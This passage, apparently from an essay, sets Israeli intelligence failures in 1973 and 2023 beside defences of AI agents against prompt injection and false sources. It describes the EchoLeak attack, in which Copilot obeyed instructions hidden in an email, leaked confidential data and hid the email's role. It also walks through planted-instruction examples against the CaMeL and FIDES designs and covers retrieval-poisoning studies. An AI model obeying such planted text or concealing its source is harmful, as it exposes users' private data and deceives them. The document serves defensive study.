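The commission blamed Zeira and the head of his research department most heavily and concluded that neither could continue in his post. It also recommended dismissing Elazar, who should have called up some of the reserves at the start of that week. It considered only the ministers' direct responsibility, found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received, and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the last morning. Many Israelis did not accept that ministers could rely on experts and escape blame for the result. According to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, the report led to Meir's resignation and the fall of her government.

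The commission's main complaint about how intelligence was organised was that the chief of staff, the ministers and the cabinet had all received one assessment from one body. Israel responded by creating rivals to that body. The Foreign Ministry set up a research department (Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*), and the Mossad built up its own analysis. But military intelligence still produced by far the most assessments, and *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (Roll, 2025) describes the question of who should give the warning as still unsettled after the 2023 attack.

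Military intelligence also created an office to argue against its own estimates. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research department, described how it worked in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers criticised the department's papers and wrote opposing ones, which went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers. The analysts they criticised could not block these papers. An analyst of any rank could also put a dissenting opinion in writing.

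### The visit that looked like a trick

On 9 November 1977 Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he was willing to go to Jerusalem and speak to the Israelis. Israeli military intelligence thought the offer was probably a trick. Mordechai Gur, the chief of staff, said in a newspaper interview that Sadat might be preparing another deception like the one in 1973. Sadat landed in Israel on 19 November, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in March 1979.

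The suspicion was understandable, since Sadat had fooled the same service four years earlier. But the analysts were again fitting new evidence to what they expected, and they now expected more hostility. An adviser who always argued for a greater threat would have made this mistake worse. The error did little harm because Menachem Begin, the prime minister, invited Sadat anyway. If Begin had deferred to his analysts as closely as Meir's government did in 1973, Israel might have missed its best chance of peace with Egypt.

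### The captured plan

Military intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and a much more detailed version, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. The plan described an assault far larger than the worst case Southern Command had prepared for, in which several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most of the senior officers who discussed the plan treated it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build one day. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command paper of about 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

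Israel obtained Hamas's plan but dismissed it, as the targets did with most of the genuine war plans in Barton Whaley's collection. The army also circulated the plan poorly. Some of the officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 version, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he learned of the plan only after the war had begun, although he had headed both military intelligence and Southern Command.

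### Why Hamas looked deterred

In February 2025 the army published parts of its own inquiry. The army admitted it had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war" and preferred to govern Gaza (Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025)). According to FDD (2025), Israeli analysts thought the fighting of May 2021 had deterred Hamas from any ground attack and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist.

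The investigators concluded that Hamas had deliberately encouraged this belief. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* recounts that Hamas publicly asked for a ceasefire while training for the invasion. Hamas also stayed out of two short wars between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023. In the weeks before the attack, it revived violent protests along the border fence, which gave its men cover to place explosives there, and then the border went quiet.

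Some of this restraint may not have been deception. Hamas came close to attacking at least twice before October 2023, and the Covid pandemic delayed its preparations for two years. If it was holding back because it wasn't ready, its behaviour would have looked much the same as pretending not to want war. The army also had some reason to stress Hamas's cunning, since being deceived is less embarrassing than ignoring a captured plan. Whether or not the restraint was deliberate deception, it confirmed what Israeli analysts already thought, so Heuer's point about preconceptions applies.

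### The junior analyst and the devil's advocate

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, took the plan seriously and reported in the summer of 2023 that Hamas had rehearsed an attack that closely resembled it. The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force that guarded the border, called her warning a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. At the end of September she noticed unusual activity and wrote again, arguing that Hamas now had trained forces that could carry out the plan when ordered. The intelligence officer put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, and Hamas attacked on the day the holidays ended.

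The devil's advocate was worried too, and on 21 and 26 September he sent papers to decision makers in the army and the government. He made the same case at two meetings of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. This account comes from a letter he wrote in December 2023, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He may have remembered his warnings as sharper than they were, but an inquiry could easily check the two papers.

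His office had the direct access that the reformers wanted, and it reached the right conclusion about two weeks in advance, but the army's estimate did not change. By then the office had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Ynetnews reports that the army had also recently set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas, and at the end of September they largely agreed that Sinwar did not want a war. Officers who preferred the usual view could therefore say it had already been tested.

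### The night of 6 October

Military intelligence and Southern Command received five warning signs that night, including movements among Hamas's rocket units. The best known was the activation of 45 Israeli SIM cards in Gaza between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Officers in the Shin Bet, the internal security service, discounted this because about as many had been activated at the same time a year earlier (Michigan Public (2025)).

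According to one account in Ynetnews, Hamas had planned to invade during the autumn holidays of 2022 but postponed the attack. If so, the activity that reassured the officers may have been preparation for the postponed attack. The Egyptian build-up of May 1973 may have misled Zeira in the same way.

Officers thought the other signs meant that leaks from a cabinet meeting had led Hamas to prepare for an Israeli assassination attempt. The army's investigators also blamed too much concern for secrecy, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Commanders did not alert the troops at the border because Hamas might notice and realise how Israel was watching it. The investigators thought the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. In 1973, Zeira's efforts to protect his listening devices had also left the army less ready.

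Each warning supplied something that the others lacked:

| Warning | What it added | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The captured plan | How Hamas would attack | Whether and when it would |
| The junior analyst's reports | That Hamas had rehearsed the plan | The date |
| The devil's advocate's papers | Why Hamas might act soon | The date and the form of the attack |
| The signs on the last night | That something might happen within hours | What it was |

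The investigators thought that a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. In 1974 the Agranat Commission had criticized the opposite problem, that one body did all the analysis. The two findings are compatible, since a country can have several groups of analysts while one office collects every warning. But each new agency makes it harder to keep the evidence in one place, and rival agencies may still agree, as in 2023, when the Shin Bet and military intelligence both misjudged Hamas.

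### What the army and the politicians dispute

Both sides accept that military intelligence had the plan and gave no warning of the attack. In 2025 a committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's investigations and found that the army had enough good information to raise an alert (Israel National News). The night before the attack, word of the warning signs reached the offices of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the defence minister. Their military secretaries did not wake them, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

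It is less clear what Netanyahu knew earlier. Ynetnews reports that he heard about the invasion plan in 2018. In October 2023 he wrote in a post that nobody had warned him that Hamas intended to go to war and that the security chiefs had told him it was deterred. He soon deleted the post and apologised for it. The army's findings support his account of what the chiefs believed. If the devil's advocate's papers reached him, they are harder to reconcile with his claim that nobody had warned him, but nobody has shown publicly that he read them. Army officers had also warned in letters in 2023 that the conflict over his plans for the courts was weakening Israel's deterrence. His office replied that the letters contained no warning of an attack from Gaza.

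The two sides also disagree about who was responsible for the assumption. For years Netanyahu's governments had tolerated Hamas's rule and allowed money from Qatar into Gaza, a policy that made sense only if Hamas wanted calm. The army's investigators wrote that military intelligence "did not help decision-makers realize that their approach was wrong", which puts part of the blame on the approach. Stein's (2024) explanation also includes leaders' worldviews and political priorities, alongside the analysts' psychology and organisation. The policy and the estimate may have influenced each other, but the army's reviews cannot show this because they did not examine the army's dealings with politicians.

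An independent inquiry could. Netanyahu resisted a state commission and proposed instead a commission whose members politicians would appoint. On 25 November 2026, after an election, parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create a state commission. The bill must still pass three more votes to become law (The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026)). The army has asked Roni Numa, another retired general, to find out why it failed to understand the plan. In July 2026 he said he had been shocked to find that some units thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)).

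### Whether reform can prevent surprise

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that nobody can eliminate failures of this kind. The evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, leaders have little time, and they often make the worst mistakes themselves. He also thought that every remedy has drawbacks. Rival analysts may give a leader contradictory advice and let him pick what he likes. A devil's advocate may become a ritual. If an office has to disagree with everything, its disagreement alone is not evidence of a problem, and only the quality of its argument can persuade a reader. Israel's commanders in September 2023 may not have known whether their devil's advocate was sincerely alarmed or just doing his job.

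Raising the alarm more readily is also expensive. Suppose an attack on an unprepared army would do 50 times as much damage as a needless mobilisation costs, and that mobilising would prevent all of it. The army should then mobilise whenever the chance of attack is above 2 per cent. But at a risk of just over 2 per cent, about 49 in 50 mobilisations will be needless, and the public and the soldiers will probably stop taking the alarms seriously after far fewer than that. A single costly alert in May 1973 strengthened Zeira's position in October.

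Abraham Ben-Zvi proposed a more specific remedy in *Hindsight and Foresight* (1976). He compared several surprise attacks and distinguished leaders' strategic assumptions about what an enemy wants from tactical signs, such as troop movements. Leaders took precautions when the two agreed but usually followed their assumptions when they conflicted, so he wanted analysts to give more weight to the signs. Both Israeli cases fit his description closely. But his advice would also have produced more false alarms, because the earlier Egyptian exercises and the SIM cards of 2022 were tactical signs too. It works best when analysts can say how the new signs differ from the old ones, for example by pointing to the unprecedented size of the Egyptian force in 1973.

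In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl studied warnings that worked as well as warnings that failed. He found that general warnings of a threat are common and rarely lead to action. Leaders act when they receive precise tactical intelligence and are already receptive to it, as the US Navy's commanders were before the battle of Midway in 1942. Marwan's last message fits this finding well, since it named the day and Meir ordered full mobilisation within hours. The devil's advocate's papers were general warnings, which Dahl would expect leaders to ignore. The junior analyst gave a precise account of the method to a reader who was not receptive.

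The successes Dahl describes also include many terrorist plots that the police stopped by arresting a few people. That takes far fewer resources than mobilising an army, so officials can act on weaker evidence. Precise warnings also tend to come late. Marwan's warning gave Israel less than a day, but the army had planned on enough time to call up its reserves in good order.

On this evidence Betts is right that no arrangement of analysts can guarantee a warning, but that doesn't mean these two attacks had to do so much harm. In 2023 the army could easily have recalled the battalion commanders who were on holiday leave, or put more aircraft over Gaza that night instead of planning to do it the next day. It could also have relied less on being warned. The Agranat Commission criticised the army for having no detailed plan to fight without its reserves after a surprise, and 51 years later the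 Turgeman committee recommended that the army make readiness for a surprise war a priority. When Hamas attacked, the Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting that day.

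## AI agents that separate reading from acting

Most AI agents read and act in a single context, the text that holds the user's request, everything the agent has opened and the actions it has already taken. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore influence anything the agent does afterwards, including making payments and messaging other people.

Some developers have therefore rebuilt the agent so that the model that reads untrusted content cannot choose any actions.

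### The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal a business's confidential data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through. It did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question about work and Copilot fetched the email together with internal documents. Copilot then followed instructions hidden in the email and put confidential details into its answer, formatted so that the employee's software sent them to the attacker when it displayed the answer, without the employee clicking on anything. As the attacker had asked, Copilot also left the email out of its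 answer, so the employee could not tell where the trouble came from.

Aim Security reported the fault to Microsoft privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection getting data out of an AI product in commercial use.

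Copilot had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination some security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI companies, mentions a proposal never to let one agent have all three. This is hard to ensure. Copilot could not send emails, and Microsoft had blocked the obvious ways for an answer to carry data out of the company, but the researchers found a way that Microsoft had missed.

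### How often attacks succeed

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Gray Swan, a security company, tests them with a collection of planted instructions and estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario succeeds. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and, for Anthropic's models, from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

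| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

The two companies may have used different sets of Gray Swan's attacks, so the table is better evidence that each company's models have improved than that one company's are safer than the other's. Anthropic reports that, in its safety tests for agents, Opus 5 improved most on prompt injection. When Opus 5 worked as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios.

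These rates are low for one user, but an attacker can try many times. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of planted instructions, up from 96.23 per cent. If somebody sent an equally good attack to 10,000 assistants, about 21 would obey it. OpenAI both trained and tested Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so a person using different methods might succeed more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten most published filters.

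### Willison's two models

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. The other, the quarantined reader, processes the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. When the reader summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as "summary 1" and gives the planner only that name. The planner can then have the software send "summary 1" to the user's manager without receiving the text itself.

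An instruction planted in the email may spoil the summary, but the model that reads the email can't send anything. The weakness is in the values that model passes back to the planner. If the planner needs an address from the email and the attacker has written a false one, the planner correctly chooses to send the document, but it goes to the wrong person. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that this gap led to the next design.

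### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published that design, CaMeL (short for Capabilities for Machine Learning), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. CaMeL keeps Willison's two models and adds a record of where every value came from. The software checks this record before each action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Priya, a colleague, the document she requested at Tuesday's meeting, and explains that her address is in the meeting notes. An outside supplier attended the meeting and can edit the notes. The planner sees only the request and a description of the available tools. From these it writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

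```
notes    = find_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
address  = reader(notes, "Priya's email address")
title    = reader(notes, "the document Priya asked for")
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program line by line. At the second and third lines, it gives the notes to the quarantined reader, which fills in the address and the title. The planner receives neither the notes nor the reader's answers.

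The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels, so the address is still marked as coming from the notes after the reader has extracted it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such agents, tracks an address taken from an untrusted email in the same way.

Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that a developer wrote in advance. The policy receives the proposed action, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". In this example, the company's policy allows an email if the user typed the address or if the recipient already has permission to read the attachment.

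When the notes are clean, the reader finds Priya's address and the title "Budget 2027". Because the address came from the notes and not from the user, the policy checks who may read the budget. Priya is allowed to, so the interpreter sends it to her.

Now suppose the supplier has edited the notes. The table compares CaMeL with an agent that reads the notes and chooses its actions in one context.

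| What the supplier plants | Agent with one context | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to send the salary file to the supplier as well | May send the salary file | Sends only the budget, because the program has no step for the salary file |
| The supplier's address in place of Priya's | Probably sends the supplier the budget | Blocks the email, because the supplier may not read the budget |
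| "Budget 2026" in place of "Budget 2027" | Probably sends Priya the old budget | Sends Priya the old budget |

CaMeL sends the old budget because doing so breaks no rule. The user asked for whatever document the notes named, and Priya has permission to read both budgets.

A stricter policy would stop more attacks, but it would also block more legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule against ever sending direct messages to untrusted recipients. If the company applied this rule to emails, the agent could not send Priya the budget even with clean notes, because her address came from a file that an outsider can edit. The user would have to type the address or approve the email.

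### CaMeL's results and costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinating agent gives tasks to specialists. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks, and tried to plant instructions 949 times for each model in each configuration. In the CaMeL configuration below, every agent ran CaMeL separately.

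| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the table shows only the effect of separating the planner from the reader. Flash Lite's rate without CaMeL is probably low because the model is weak. It completed only 28 per cent of the harmless tasks and may have been no better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. In a large test, adaptive attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

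The study also measured CaMeL's effect on ordinary work, using 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, with no attacks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. More capable models seem to perform better under the restrictions. But they also resist more attacks unaided, so with these two models CaMeL prevented a good deal of useful work while stopping very few attacks of the kind tested.

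Much of the drawback comes from having the planner write its program before it has seen any data. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out how it is arranged. CaMeL's planner needs that information beforehand, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output to every tool. Developers can do this once for each tool, but tasks in which the next step depends on the content are harder to fix. If the user asks the agent to carry out whatever jobs the meeting notes assign to her, the planner can't write the steps, because only the notes contain them.

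### FIDES and other successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers designed partly for tasks of this kind. Its planner chooses one action at a time, so it can use some of the results of earlier actions. FIDES labels each piece of data for confidentiality (who may see it) and integrity (whether an outsider could have written it). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planner only a name for it, as Willison proposed. The planner may open the text, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policies forbid most consequential actions.

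The planner can also learn from the text more safely by asking the quarantined reader a yes-or-no question. Suppose the user asks the agent to look through three emails and, if one of them proposes a meeting, to put it in the calendar. The planner needs to know only whether there is a proposal, and can then have the reader fill in the date and the names. An attacker could produce a false appointment this way, but could hardly fit a new instruction into a yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues left yes-or-no answers out of the version they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

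The tests of FIDES also used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on. Without the policies, FIDES still hid the planted text, but the planner could choose to open it, and 21 attacks succeeded. That was about as many as succeeded against the best rival defence tested, which removes tools the task does not need.

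The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The averages give the four areas equal weight.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

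Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. But its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. The loss partly reflects the age of GPT-4o, which often confused the names of stored texts. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks, up from 41 per cent.

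Better models can't recover all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says. FIDES blocks the payment because outside text determined it, as in a prompt injection. Here the user wanted the text to be obeyed, but a label that records only where the text came from doesn't show that. More than 40 per cent of the banking tasks and of the chat tasks depended on the data in this way, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

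CaMeL applies its policies as each action comes up, so it may discover a forbidden step only after hours of work. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. In their example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a possible route through the program reaches the disconnection without an approval, CaMeLoT rejects the program and describes the fault to the planner, which tries again. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in the program to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

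Planted text can also appear in the description of a third-party tool. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep information from one request to the next, discusses a design called abstract planning, in which the planner describes the abilities it needs without seeing the names or descriptions of the installed tools. The agent gets stuck if no installed tool matches the planner's description.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A policy for sending email can check the recipient and the attachment, but a policy for clicks has little to check, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the separated designs to such agents. The planner still fixes the order of the actions, but a malicious web page may mislead the model that reads the screen about where to click.

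### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, however persuasive it is, because the planner never receives that text. Tests alone could not establish this. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 attempts, a result that on its own is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the user's request and the tool descriptions are honest.

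An attacker can still change a value within the limits of the policy, as with the old budget. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of some emails, one of which instructs the reader to produce an empty summary. The agent then sends the user's manager a blank message without violating any policy. A false statement that contains no instruction can get through in the same way.

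The attacker may also be able to choose between actions already in the plan. Suppose the program cancels a hotel booking if the notes show that the meeting is off. The supplier can cause the cancellation by writing that the meeting is off, although he could not have added a cancellation to a program without one.

The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address too. The coordinator correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as instructions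 from its user, so its planner read the planted line and added the extra email. The label marking the summary as untrusted was lost between the two agents, much as the CIA's warning about a Russian source was lost inside the Pentagon.

Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their tests worked this way. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted text. They fix this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the labels attached to the data, and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains a tool's output. After this change, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed about 3 percentage points fewer tasks than with ordinary CaMeL.

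A policy also covers only the actions its developer thought to include. In EchoLeak, the data leaked when the employee's software displayed an answer. A developer who wrote policies for sending emails and sharing files, but considered displaying an answer harmless, could have separated reading from acting and still left the same vulnerability.

### Limiting the harm or separating by design

OpenAI treats prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or secrets, and expects some of it to succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service clerk who can give refunds only up to a limit set by software. To decide where an agent needs such limits, OpenAI looks for sources and sinks. A source, such as an email, gives an attacker a way to influence the agent. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following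 a link. The agent can still read emails and choose its own actions, but OpenAI puts a control at the sink. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party, the kind of leak EchoLeak caused.

This approach keeps the agent useful for open-ended work, including tasks where the user wants it to act on what it reads. It also improves as models do. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but says using one won't always be practical or affordable. When it isn't, OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls they would place on a human in the same job.

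Costa and colleagues argue that trained resistance and filters are not enough where mistakes have serious consequences, as in banking and medicine, because nobody can say in advance how well they will work against a new method of attack. They also distrust the usual backup of asking the user to confirm, because users tire of the questions and an attacker can deceive them too. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that people who click through every request give only "the illusion of oversight". It recommends firm limits on tools and data, enforced outside the model, with trained filters as an addition.

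Both sides accept that ordinary software should stand between a language model and a dangerous action, but they disagree about whether a model that has read untrusted text may still decide what to do next. The answer depends on how much damage the agent could do and how often attacks would succeed without the separation.

Suppose an agent reads one document for each task, one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys 0.2 per cent of these instructions, about the rate in OpenAI's internal tests. It then does something harmful once in 500,000 tasks. Suppose also that separating the planner from the reader prevents this, but makes the agent fail at 13.4 per cent of tasks that it would otherwise have completed, as it did for the two strongest models in the tests of CaMeL. The developer then loses 67,000 completed tasks for each harmful action prevented. That trade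 would be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, but not for one that can only edit a calendar.

The answer changes greatly if an attacker finds a better method. The email about company restructuring that fooled ChatGPT in 2025 worked half the time. At that rate the agent would do something harmful once in every 2,000 tasks, and preventing that one harmful action would mean giving up only 268 completed tasks. A developer who relies on a model's resistance is therefore assuming that the published rates will hold against attackers who have studied that model, and the record of published filters gives some reason to doubt this.

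## False content without instructions: how AI agents weigh sources

Separating the planner from the reader does not protect against a document that contains false claims but no instructions. Suppose a company asks an agent whether a supplier is solvent, and the supplier's owner has published three web pages falsely stating that auditors approved the accounts. This is the closest an AI agent comes to the position of an analyst reading a double agent's reports. The agent's answer depends on how much weight the model gives each document.

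### Early experiments

Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a collection for the documents that best match the question and gives the model a few of them. In 2024 Zou and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, an attack on such systems. They added five false texts for each question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90 per cent of the time. The collection's size gave little protection because the model read only the few documents the search returned, and the researchers had written theirs to match the question.

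The same year, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues gave models web pages that disagreed on controversial questions. The models judged pages mostly by their relevance to the question and largely ignored things people look for, such as scientific references. This helps explain why PoisonedRAG worked, since an attacker can easily make a page relevant.

### Labels that say who the source is

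Wan's team studied what kinds of evidence convince a model, but not how much the source matters. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 models that anyone can download. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, so that only the named source gave a reason to choose one fact over the other. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

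Models do much worse when they have to know for themselves which sources are reliable. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a real news site had given a different figure, and asked again. Across about 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models, up to GPT-5, were better at moving towards true figures but no better at favouring reliable sites.

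A label can also state how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions and told them that a source had picked a particular answer, which was wrong. They described the source as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

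| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | Source "correct 50% of the time" | Source "correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma discounted the poor source. Qwen followed it about a quarter of the time whatever its label, so a warning that it was unreliable would have been useless. GPT-5.4 rarely followed the source at all, though it answered only 46 per cent of the questions correctly by itself. A source that really was right 90 per cent of the time would usually have been the better guide, so rarely following it may not be safer. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and they might do better if allowed to reason.

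These experiments measure choices, whereas *Label Over Logic?* (2026) measured confidence directly, by asking models how sure they were that an argument contained a fallacy. The paper reports that source labels made little difference, which is reasonable because an argument is equally fallacious whoever makes it.

### Recognising a poor source and acting on it

A model may ignore a source's track record either because it hasn't understood the record or despite understanding it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested these two possibilities separately. They gave each model scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often in the past, and asked which source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked which version of events the evidence supported, then swapped the two records and asked again.

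| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source. GPT-6 Sol always followed it, while Qwen3.8 ignored the record. A developer who checks only that a model can interpret source labels would therefore miss most of the difference between these models.

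Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between checking an answer and using it. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, supplying answers from tools and other outside sources. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time when they received it as outside evidence.

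They also measured how likely each model was to give an answer before it saw any evidence, and found that wrong answers the model already considered plausible were the most persuasive. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. If a model is already inclined to make the mistake 137, a faulty calculator that reports 137 will mislead it more easily than one that reports some other wrong number. Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula, given here for the odds of the supplied answer against the correct one:

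log odds after = *w* × log odds before + the pull of the evidence

For a reader who follows Bayes' theorem, *w* is 1, but in the arithmetic tests it was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially gives the correct answer nine times the probability of the planted one. If *w* is 0.5, that ratio falls to three (the square root of nine) before the evidence is counted. A planted answer therefore works best when it matches the model's own error, much as Heuer argued about human beliefs. But a model also gives up a correct answer more easily than it should.

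### Several documents with one origin

The owner of the insolvent supplier put up three pages because three look more convincing than one. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much this helps. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. The models could not know anything about these people, so the reports were almost their only evidence. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

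| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

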